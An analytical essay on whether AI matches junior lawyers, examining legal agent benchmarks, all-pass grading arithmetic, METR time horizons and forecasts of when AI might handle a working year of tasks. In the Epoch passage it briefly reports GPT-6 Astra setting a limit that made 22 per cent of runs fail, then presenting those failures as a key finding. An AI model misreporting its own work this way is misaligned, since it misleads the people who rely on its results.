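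A defender of premise 1 can reply that this makes the evidence stronger. If AI explains contract law better than most professors, and often matches lawyers with a decade or more in practice, it should surely match someone who left law school last year. That inference seems right to me for legal knowledge and finished written work, though it assumes that more senior lawyers score higher on whatever the test measures.

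*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and models had to predict a term hidden from a contract. Guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. Lay readers were right 55 per cent of the time, and law students did only slightly better. On one part of the test, models without access to tools beat the lawyers but only matched the lay readers and the students. The models' win over the lawyers is misleading on its own, because the lay readers also beat the lawyers on that part.

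AI probably matches junior lawyers on research questions, document review and self-contained drafting, and by now it may well be some way ahead. But this is mostly inferred from how AI compares with other groups of people. A large firm could test it directly, because it already has the instructions it gave its first-years and the drafts they sent back. The drafts would need to date from before about 2023, since later ones may be partly written by AI.

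## Whether AI can finish a whole assignment without a material error

The comparisons so far measure average quality, so they don't show how reliably AI can complete a whole assignment. In 2026 several organisations began testing this by failing any piece of work that lacks even one required element.

### All-pass grading

Under all-pass grading, a task counts as complete only if the work satisfies every criterion in the task's rubric. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks a model completes, and the criterion pass rate is the share of individual criteria it satisfies. A model that misses one or two criteria in nearly every task can satisfy 95 per cent of the criteria and still complete almost none of the tasks.

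Harvey, the legal software company, adopted this rule for its Legal Agent Benchmark, a large set of test assignments for AI agents. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) give the example of a fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. In a short message, a partner tells the agent to find the change-of-control clauses in the company's contracts. These clauses give the other party certain rights if the company gets a new owner. The agent must then write a memo for the deal team and the board. The eight relevant contracts are mixed in with files that may be irrelevant. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is incomplete rather than 80 per cent useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal or surface after it closes.

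That seems right for a report about to go to a client, but it is less convincing as a standard for a junior's first draft, which a senior associate expects to send back with comments. The criteria cover severity ratings and formatting choices as well as facts and conclusions, so a task can fail without containing an error the client would care about. An all-pass rate can therefore be much lower than the share of work free of material errors, and how much lower depends on what the experts put in the rubric.

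### Legal research

Some rubrics come closer to listing only what matters. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions of US law. The team works for Vals AI, the company behind the *VLAIR* studies. Fifteen practising lawyers, with 15 years' experience on average, wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. They listed only criteria that a correct answer must meet and weighted them from one to three, with three for points such as the central legal conclusion. The models could search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours. An answer failed if it missed any criterion or if any link did not lead to the authority cited.

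All-pass grading gives three models zero on the same question, although they failed it in quite different ways. The question concerns a Virginia haulage company that chose two refrigerated trailers, which a finance company then bought and leased to it. The compressors failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt and the haulage company stopped paying rent. The answer depends on the rules for finance leases, under which a business generally has to keep paying even if the equipment breaks. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited nothing. Grok 4.3 never opened the case-law database and earned 76 per cent of the credit. A supervising lawyer would probably find the Opus answer much the easiest to repair.

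Claude Opus 4.8 did best over the full set, earning 85.4 per cent of the weighted credit and answering 42.9 per cent of the questions completely. Much of the gap between those figures comes from significant errors. Averaged over the 13 models, 29.5 per cent of answers missed at least one criterion of the highest weight, and these made up about 41 per cent of all failures. Another 4.3 per cent met every criterion and failed only because of a bad citation.

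The 29.5 per cent figure is probably the best available estimate of how often these agents made an error a lawyer would call material. It is an average over strong and weak models, so the strongest presumably did better.

Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities or conflicting ones. The average all-pass rate was 20.4 per cent on those questions and 29.9 per cent on the rest. Drozdov and colleagues found that longer rubrics did not explain the difference. Making more tool calls did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question, compared with 29 for Opus 4.8, and answered 15.5 per cent of questions completely.

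Newer models have improved on these results. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), dated 5 November, uses 208 of the questions, which Vals AI keeps private. Gemini 4 Carbon leads, answering 116 of them completely (55.8 per cent). Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each answer 115, so the order of the top four is not meaningful. Claude Opus 4.8, which led the original study, scores 43.8 per cent on the same questions. No model exceeds 46 per cent in family law, the hardest area on average.

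OpenAI's Astra for Law combines the GPT-6.2 Astra model with a large index of legal sources and instructions for researching and writing legal answers. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that in Vals AI's evaluation of 16 November, the system answered 112 of the 208 questions (53.8 per cent) completely and earned 90.9 per cent of the available credit. In September, it had answered about 46 per cent completely.

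In September, OpenAI had reported a score eight points higher from its own test, 54 per cent on 200 questions from a separate validation set, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law*. The two sets seem about equally hard, since the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored roughly 39 per cent on both. Whatever the reason for the difference, the scores on Vals AI's private test questions are safer to quote.

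### Harvey's benchmark and its versions

Harvey's tasks are longer and end in a finished document. The first release had 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law and over 75,000 grading criteria, an average of a little over 60 per task. Lawyers created the tasks by breaking real client matters into the pieces that a partner would give an associate. The instructions average 50 words, and the agent has to work out which documents in the file are relevant. Language models grade the results one criterion at a time.

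The early scores were very low. In Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, published on 26 May, Claude Opus 4.7 came first by completing 7.1 per cent of a private set of tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 2.1 per cent. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, a sizeable difference when the best score was 7.1. (This is a correlation. The agents that revised may also have been better in other ways.)

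Other organisations have since built their own versions. Artificial Analysis launched LAB-AA in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) and revised it in *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for another version as of 19 November. Mercor, a company that sells test tasks and training data made by professionals, reports scores on 1,749 public tasks in *Harvey LAB*.

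| Version | Best system | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's private set, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| LAB-AA v1.0, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% |
| LAB-AA v1.1, November 2026 | Astra for Law | 20.8% |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |
| Mercor's run on public tasks | not named | 27.4% |

The scores in the table are not comparable, so they should not be read as a fourfold rise in six months. The versions use different tools and AI judges, and Harvey has corrected the tasks between versions. For the latest Vals version, it removed 17 criteria that no answer could have satisfied. Under all-pass grading, those criteria could have made up to 14 per cent of the 120 tasks impossible. A further drawback of Mercor's tasks is that they are public, so developers can train models on them.

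LAB-AA v1.1 adds a check for hallucinations, which are claims that the source documents do not support. Work scores zero if it contains even one material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. The check greatly lowers some models' scores. Muse Spark 1.3 satisfied 96.0 per cent of the criteria but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, so its final score was 8.9 per cent. A rubric mainly tests whether the required points are present, so work can satisfy it and still contain false statements. The Vals version has no hallucination check, so some of the work that Gemini 4 Argon completed there may contain invented facts.

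Following the same two models through each version makes progress easier to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's own benchmark | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| LAB-AA v1.1 | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1 | 7.1% | 16.3% |

Eleven weeks later, the newer model completed between 1.7 and 3.2 times as many assignments as the older one. That improvement is fast, and it does not depend on one organisation's choice of judges. The legal configuration adds less. OpenAI emphasises that Astra for Law beat GPT-6.2 Astra by nearly 40 per cent on LAB-AA (20.8 to 15.0), but on Harvey's own benchmark the lead was about 11 per cent (16.2 to 14.6).

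### Higher scores on shorter rubrics

A third benchmark, Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), gives a much more favourable picture. Teams of professionals acted out whole projects for five to ten days, taking roles such as partner and associate and producing the emails, messages and documents that a real project would. They then wrote tasks that an agent could carry out using those files. Of the 480 tasks, 160 are for corporate lawyers, and the experts expected them to take a person 2.4 hours each.

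In January 2026 Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on the legal tasks, completed 25.9 per cent of them. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 73.4 per cent. On an average task, that model satisfied 88.9 per cent of the criteria. Across all three professions, Mercor lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 per cent.

Mercor changed the benchmark between the two scores, so part of the rise may not reflect better models. The revision that Mercor (2026) announced in September stopped rewarding noncommittal answers, which should have made the test harder, but it also changed the task specifications and the tools. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists 240 tasks, half the original number. Still, the increase from 26 to 73 per cent is too large to attribute to these changes alone.

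GPT-6 Astra completes 73 per cent of the legal tasks in APEX-Agents and about 7 per cent of Harvey's on the Vals version. Much of the difference comes from the rubrics, since legal tasks in the January version of APEX-Agents had 4.57 criteria on average and Harvey's have more than 60. Only 20 of the 160 APEX-Agents legal tasks required a file, and the rest required just a message. All-pass rates from different benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to relative reliability without knowing how finely each rubric divides the work.

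Vidgen and colleagues also ran every task eight times, which none of the other studies did. Across the three professions, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0 per cent of tasks on a single attempt, 36.7 per cent at least once in eight attempts, and only 13.4 per cent on all eight. The model is now old, but repeated runs can show a supervisor how reliably an agent will repeat a good result. Running an agent eight times makes up for its inconsistency only if somebody can tell which of the eight results is right.

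### The arithmetic of the last few errors

Suppose a rubric has *n* criteria, and a model satisfies each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it satisfies all of them is

*A* = *p*ⁿ

On the Vals version, Gemini 4 Argon satisfied 96.3 per cent of the criteria. If *n* is 62, a reasonable figure for Harvey's rubrics, then *A* is 0.963⁶², or about 10 per cent. The model actually completed 27.1 per cent of the assignments.

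The difference must arise mainly because errors cluster. An agent that overlooks a contract fails every criterion about that contract, while one that understands the deal correctly gets many related points right at once. The same number of errors then falls on fewer assignments, so more assignments have no errors. Differences in rubric length also contribute. A mixture of 30-criterion and 94-criterion tasks has the same average length, but at 96.3 per cent per criterion it would give an all-pass rate of about 18 per cent even if errors were independent.

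Gemini 4 Argon misses an average of 2.3 criteria per task (3.7 per cent of 62). Since it misses none in 27 per cent of the tasks, it misses an average of a little over three in the others. A partner reading one of its failed reports would typically find about three gaps in otherwise sound work, which might be formatting slips or missed liabilities.

The formula can also be run backwards to find the accuracy that a given all-pass rate would require.

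| Errors per 1,000 criteria | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 96.3% | 10% |
| 11 | 98.9% | 50% |
| 1.7 | 99.8% | 90% |

This is encouraging for people who expect AI to overtake lawyers soon. A gain of 2.6 percentage points per criterion, which would look trivial on a chart of average scores, raises the all-pass rate from 10 to 50 per cent. A firm might have to correct every draft for years and then, quite suddenly, find that most need no correction. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) similarly argues that legal AI is of limited use on its own below some hard-to-define level of dependability and becomes immensely powerful above it.

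Sceptics can use the same table. Raising the share of assignments finished without a material error from 10 to 50 per cent requires eliminating 70 per cent of the errors. Raising it from 50 to 90 per cent requires eliminating 85 per cent of those that remain, and these are likely to be harder to eliminate. Some will probably involve conflicting authorities, a persistent weakness in Legal Research Bench.

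The all-pass rate has also risen more slowly than the formula implies. On LAB-AA v1.1, GPT-6 Astra satisfied 90.6 per cent of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 93.8 per cent. With 62 independent criteria, that gain should have raised the all-pass rate almost ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.9 per cent. The observed rate less than doubled, from 8.6 to 15.0 per cent. Today's rates are higher than the formula predicts because errors cluster in the harder assignments, leaving the easier ones clean early. Further gains are slower because the remaining errors are concentrated in those harder assignments. I therefore expect all-pass rates to climb quickly, but less steeply than they would if errors were independent.

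Imperfect grading could also keep the rates well below 100 per cent, and some of the last errors to disappear may be grading errors. A judge that wrongly failed one satisfied criterion in a hundred, at random, would reject a flawless 62-criterion report 46 per cent of the time.

### Why Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5 per cent

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is among the strongest models on general measures of ability. But it completed 5.0 per cent of the assignments on the Vals version of Harvey's benchmark, compared with 21.7 per cent for Inkling 2 Small and 15.8 per cent for Mistral Large 4. Vals AI does not explain why Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower than these two models.

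Chance cannot account for the gap between scores of 5 and 27 per cent, because with 120 tasks their standard errors are only about two and four points. A fault in Vals AI's software is also an unlikely explanation, because Artificial Analysis used different software and different judges and still recorded only 7.2 per cent for Fable 5.2. The model scored 6.4 per cent at medium effort, so setting it to think for longer barely helped.

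Another possible cause of the gap is the fallback arrangement, under which a Fable model sometimes passes a request to another Claude model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 did this on nine of 122 tasks in a different professional test. If it did so equally often here, and every one of those tasks failed as a result, the fallback would have lowered its score by about seven points, leaving most of the gap unexplained. The model doesn't seem to have refused the work either, since it spent an average of half an hour and $19 on each assignment.

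Hallucinations explain part of Fable 5.2's low score on LAB-AA, where it averaged 0.75 material hallucinations per task, against 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra. They cannot directly explain its Vals score, because that version does not penalise them. But Fable 5.2 also satisfied fewer of the criteria on LAB-AA, 91.0 per cent. That is a severe handicap under all-pass grading, because with 62 criteria it means between five and six omissions per assignment, more than twice as many as Gemini 4 Argon made on the Vals version. GPT-6 Astra, which satisfied 90.6 per cent of the criteria on LAB-AA, scored almost as badly on the Vals version, at 7.1 per cent. The share of criteria satisfied on LAB-AA does not fully predict the Vals score, however, since Qwen 4 Max satisfied about as many as Fable 5.2 and yet completed 21.3 per cent of the assignments on the Vals version.

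The immediate reason for Fable 5.2's poor result on Harvey's assignments is probably that it leaves too many required points out of long documents. It does not seem to be weak at law, since its predecessor, Fable 5.1, finished one question behind the leader on Legal Research Bench. Other recent Claude models also did poorly on Harvey's assignments, with 9.2 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 10.4 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that the underlying cause is something in how Anthropic trains its models.

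The most likely underlying explanation is that other developers have trained their models more directly for this kind of work. Such training can make a large difference. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported that Applied Compute trained GLM 4.7, a middling model, on almost 2,000 cases prepared by experts. The trained model rose to first place in corporate law on APEX-Agents, with 26.6 per cent. Harvey also found that further training on legal material substantially improved Kimi K3's performance on Harvey's private tasks. Nobody has shown that this is why smaller models beat Fable 5.2, but it would explain why they do so here and not on Legal Research Bench.

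If this explanation is correct, the weakness should be fairly easy to fix, because developers can train for completeness in legal documents. But it would also mean that general ability is a poor guide to reliability in legal work, since a prediction of Fable 5.2's score based on its general ability would have been badly wrong.

### What a junior associate would score

None of these benchmarks includes an all-pass rate for lawyers. The human figure in Legal Research Bench measures how often lawyers agreed when grading the models' answers, not how well lawyers answer the questions. On these benchmarks, Harvey, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI compare models only with one another. The *VLAIR* study of October 2025 had a human baseline, but Vals AI (2025) compared average weighted scores, not all-pass rates.

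APEX-Agents came closest to measuring how often human experts would pass. Vidgen and colleagues had experts do 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch to check that the tasks were feasible, the rubrics fair and the time estimates accurate. These experts had not written or reviewed the tasks they were given. They took 1.37 hours per task on average, and the exercise exposed a minor fault in about one task in ten. The paper does not report how many of their answers would have passed. The reference answers met every criterion, but the experts who wrote them had checked them against the rubrics while writing.

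A competent lawyer probably would not score near 100 per cent. In the 2024 contract-review study, junior lawyers caught about 85 per cent of the issues. If the chance of catching each issue were independent, a junior with that success rate would find all nine issues in Harvey's change-of-control task only 23 per cent of the time (0.85⁹), and would still have to get the severity ratings, sums and recommendations right. The real figure could be lower, or it could be higher, since a junior who has understood one contract may well understand the next, and juniors at large firms often have days for a task like this. The best AI systems complete 27 per cent of such assignments, which would put them well ahead of juniors if juniors complete 10 per cent on a first draft, but far behind if juniors complete 60 per cent.

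Finding out would take one junior only about ten working weeks, or ten juniors one week, at 2.4 hours for each of the 160 legal tasks in the original APEX-Agents. Until somebody publishes juniors' results on these tasks, premise 1, in the sense of equal reliability, is neither confirmed nor refuted. The low all-pass rates do show that a firm cannot let an agent finish these assignments unsupervised, but firms do not let first-year associates do that either.

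A fair comparison would also have to count whether juniors and agents disclose gaps and doubts, which all-pass grading ignores. A junior who cannot find the amendment to a lease can ask for it, or hand in the memo with a note that the amendment is missing. The agents in APEX-Agents had instructions not to ask for help or clarification. On Harvey's benchmark, an agent that warned the partner about a gap would fail, as would one that concealed it. Drozdov and colleagues suggest that future tests should measure whether agents admit uncertainty, ask for clarification or defer to a human reviewer. An agent that made three mistakes per report but reliably marked the doubtful passages might save a supervisor more time than one that made a single mistake and didn't mark it.

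## Projecting the trend forward to a date

Premise 2 of the five-step argument is that AI's ability will keep rising at roughly its recent rate. The legal benchmarks for agents date only from 2026, and their makers have already revised them, so the record is too short to project from. So forecasters who want a date for AI overtaking lawyers usually use a longer trend from software and assume law will follow it.

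### What an extrapolation assumes

Projecting a trend forward assumes that a one-unit increase represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Celsius works this way, since a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming at 5 degrees as at 25. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has such equal units, so a chart alone cannot show whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". Ten extra points on a test may be a trivial gain at one end of the scale and a large advance at the other.

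The projection also assumes that the causes of past growth will continue. A child who grows six centimetres a year until age ten will not keep growing at that rate until sixty. Much of the progress in AI has come from fast-growing budgets for computing power, and those budgets have limits. When the trend is based on software tasks, the projection also assumes that AI will improve at legal work in the same way, which is the assumption lawyers have most reason to question.

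### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend is in the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

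The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful to a supervisor than a uniform 50 per cent success rate, because a firm could learn which kinds of task the model reliably gets right.

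According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

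Horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, cited an interval from 5 to 66 hours for another model. The estimates are uncertain partly because few people have done the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks.

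The pace of the trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size shifts a projected date by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent pace. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

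Whether the trend carries over to law is harder to judge. In its study of other domains, METR found similar exponential growth but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A difference in level would matter much less than a difference in pace. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so if horizons in law were a tenth as long as in software but grew equally fast, they would reach any given length only a year later. If they grew more slowly, the gap would widen every year.

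### From 27 hours to a working year

If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches *T* hours is

months = *d* × log₂(*T* / *h*)

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double 6.2 times from 27 hours to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, until autumn 2028. At half that speed, which is close to METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, it would take 45 months, which delays the date by less than two years, to summer 2030.

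The projected model would succeed only half the time, which would be unacceptable in a junior associate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to the excitement over METR's chart in May 2026, Gary Marcus called 50 per cent a low bar and pointed out that METR has no data for 95 or 99 per cent. METR answers that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because those for 50 and 80 per cent have risen in much the same way.

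A similar trend still starts from a much lower level, and a rough calculation shows how much lower. Marcus put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, at 16 hours for 50 per cent success. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put it at 4 hours for 80 per cent. METR's type of curve, drawn through those two points, has a simple form:

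*p* = 1 / (1 + *t* / *h*)

Here *p* is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. If the same curve applies to a model with a 27-hour horizon, the projection changes as follows.

| Required success rate | Longest task now | Months to 2,000 hours, recent pace | Months at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 22 | 45 |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | 30 | 59 |
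| 90% | 3 hours | 34 | 68 |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 46 | 92 |

The last row extrapolates the curve far beyond the data, so the 16-minute figure could easily be wrong by a large factor. But the table suggests that requiring near-perfect work delays the date by about two years at the recent pace and about four years at half that pace. Marcus's objection is therefore a serious one about what AI can do unsupervised today, but if the trend holds, it is weaker for the 2030s.

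The 2,000-hour target is also too demanding in one respect. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. Most of a junior's year consists of separate assignments lasting hours or days, and an AI would not need a 2,000-hour horizon to do them. It might need one for a long trial, where each step depends on what happened earlier.

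If law behaved like software, models' horizons would already exceed the length of most junior assignments, but the legal benchmarks suggest that law lags behind. GPT-6 Astra completes 73 per cent of the corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents, which experts expected to take 2.4 hours each. On the curve above, that corresponds to a horizon between six and seven hours, about two doublings behind the best software figure. Its 7 per cent on Harvey's much stricter test would correspond to about 45 minutes if those assignments take a lawyer ten hours, which is a guess. On these numbers, law is between seven months and a year and a half behind software, and much of that range comes from how finely the rubrics divide the work.

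The calculation also leaves out the other people involved in legal work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out differences between the tests and real jobs that METR itself lists. In the tests, software scores every task, no task involves another agent, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. In litigation, the other side responds to each move and looks for weaknesses, and a missed deadline may end the claim. Negotiation is also adversarial, and a client may change the instructions halfway through. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

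METR's human times also come from people new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelance contractor. The horizon is therefore a fair comparison with a junior in the first week on a matter, but a poor one with a partner who has advised the same client for ten years and could do in half an hour what takes the newcomer a day.

Naam tried to measure this gap between tests and ordinary work using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff. At 80 per cent success, AI could handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. METR had recognised that experts doing familiar work might be up to ten times faster than the people it timed, but this difference in speed accounts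 for only part of the discrepancy.

Starting from 16 minutes, a 2,000-hour task is 12.9 doublings away. At 3.6 months each, AI would get there in 46 months, in the second half of 2030, rather than the 30 months that the benchmark implies for 80 per cent success. Naam also found that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This weakens the forecast more than the low starting point does, because slower growth adds to the delay with every doubling, while a low starting point adds a fixed delay. However, four or five months of data from one company are too few to establish a slower pace, and staff may have given AI harder tasks as they came to trust it.

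### Freelance projects and an office's own work

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by testing AI on jobs that clients commissioned. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and graphic design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The organisers do not list law among the fields.

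*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent automated 2.5 per cent of its freelance projects. Nine months later, in July 2026, the best result was Claude Fable 5's 16.1 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3 per cent for that model, released in November, compared with 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

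| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | not named | 2.5% | 1 to 39 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 1 to 5.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 1 to 1.4 |

A share cannot keep doubling, since it would soon pass 100 per cent, but the odds can. They improved about 27-fold in 13 months. At the same rate, they would reach 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of projects, in another ten months, around September 2027. This projection is even more fragile than METR's because it rests on three points, and the test conditions changed between them. The July tests added better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised each draft, and allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Clients may not care whether the improvement came from the model or from these changes, but the difference matters for the forecast because adding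 a critic for the first time is a one-off gain.

The index also provides the clearest evidence against applying METR's method to other work. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer. The models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. If legal work resembles this mixture more than it resembles coding, how long a task takes a lawyer is a poor guide to what AI will manage next, and the legal horizon calculated above loses most of its value.

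Fable 5.2's results are also direct evidence that a large improvement in one kind of work need not extend to another. It more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on freelance projects but completed only 5 per cent of Harvey's legal assignments on the Vals version.

To save money on grading, the organisers built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. It ranked the models correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 more than twofold. Harvey's legal benchmark also relies on AI judges, which could inflate its scores too, though probably by less, because checking a memo against a rubric is easier than opening a 3D model to see whether it is real. Even so, if a judge overestimates models more as they improve, the trend will look steeper than it is.

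Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest then available, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

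These results fit the low all-pass rates in law, but they do not show that progress has stopped. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average score therefore leaves out the one task where AI had clearly succeeded.

### Whether the causes will keep operating

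Developers have trained their models hardest on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. When Epoch AI examined whether progress had accelerated, it noted that the three measures showing an acceleration are concentrated in those two fields. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If so, the 3.6-month doubling time shows how fast models improve when developers concentrate on a field that suits their methods.

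METR's November tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second result is more worrying for law, since much of a litigator's work is judging how strong an argument is.

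But developers can turn their attention to law, and have begun to, as the gains from training on expert-written legal cases show. The freelance projects are also hard to check automatically, yet scores on them rose quickly. Progress outside code and mathematics is therefore clearly possible, but it is doubtful whether it can sustain their pace for several years, as a legal forecast using the 3.6-month figure assumes.

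Computing power may limit progress in every field at once. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after METR's January update, put the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace partly to reinforcement learning. This had started with a small share of developers' computing budgets, so it could grow faster than the budgets themselves. That extra growth ends once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share, and the analysis forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

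The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year. But a trend line fitted over many months would reveal a recent slowdown only after a delay, and the forecast still has a year to run. The argument is sound, because shifting resources from one use to another can raise growth only while there are resources left to shift. Legal forecasters should therefore give real weight to the 45-month projection.

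Data could limit progress more in law than in coding, because firms' drafts and advice are confidential. The expert-written cases suggest that developers can pay for some of the missing data. A record of which advice turned out well would be harder to buy, since the results may take years to emerge.

Progress may not slow, however, if AI speeds up AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR concluded that, on tasks that are easy to measure, the company was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Its best guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex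 Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, the 6.2 doublings would take 11 months, and the horizon would reach a working year in October 2027. Applying the speed-up that METR found to the 3.6-month doubling time would count some of AI's help twice, because the recent trend already includes it. The date would come earlier only if that help continued to grow. Faster research on code would not by itself supply what legal training lacks, such as a quick way to tell good advice from bad.

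### Jaggedness and moving benchmarks

AI ability is jagged, meaning that it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that look no harder. This makes a single date misleading, because AI may pass lawyers at one part of a job years before another. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 and called it "Jagged AGI" on the blog One Useful Thing in November 2026. He takes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer.

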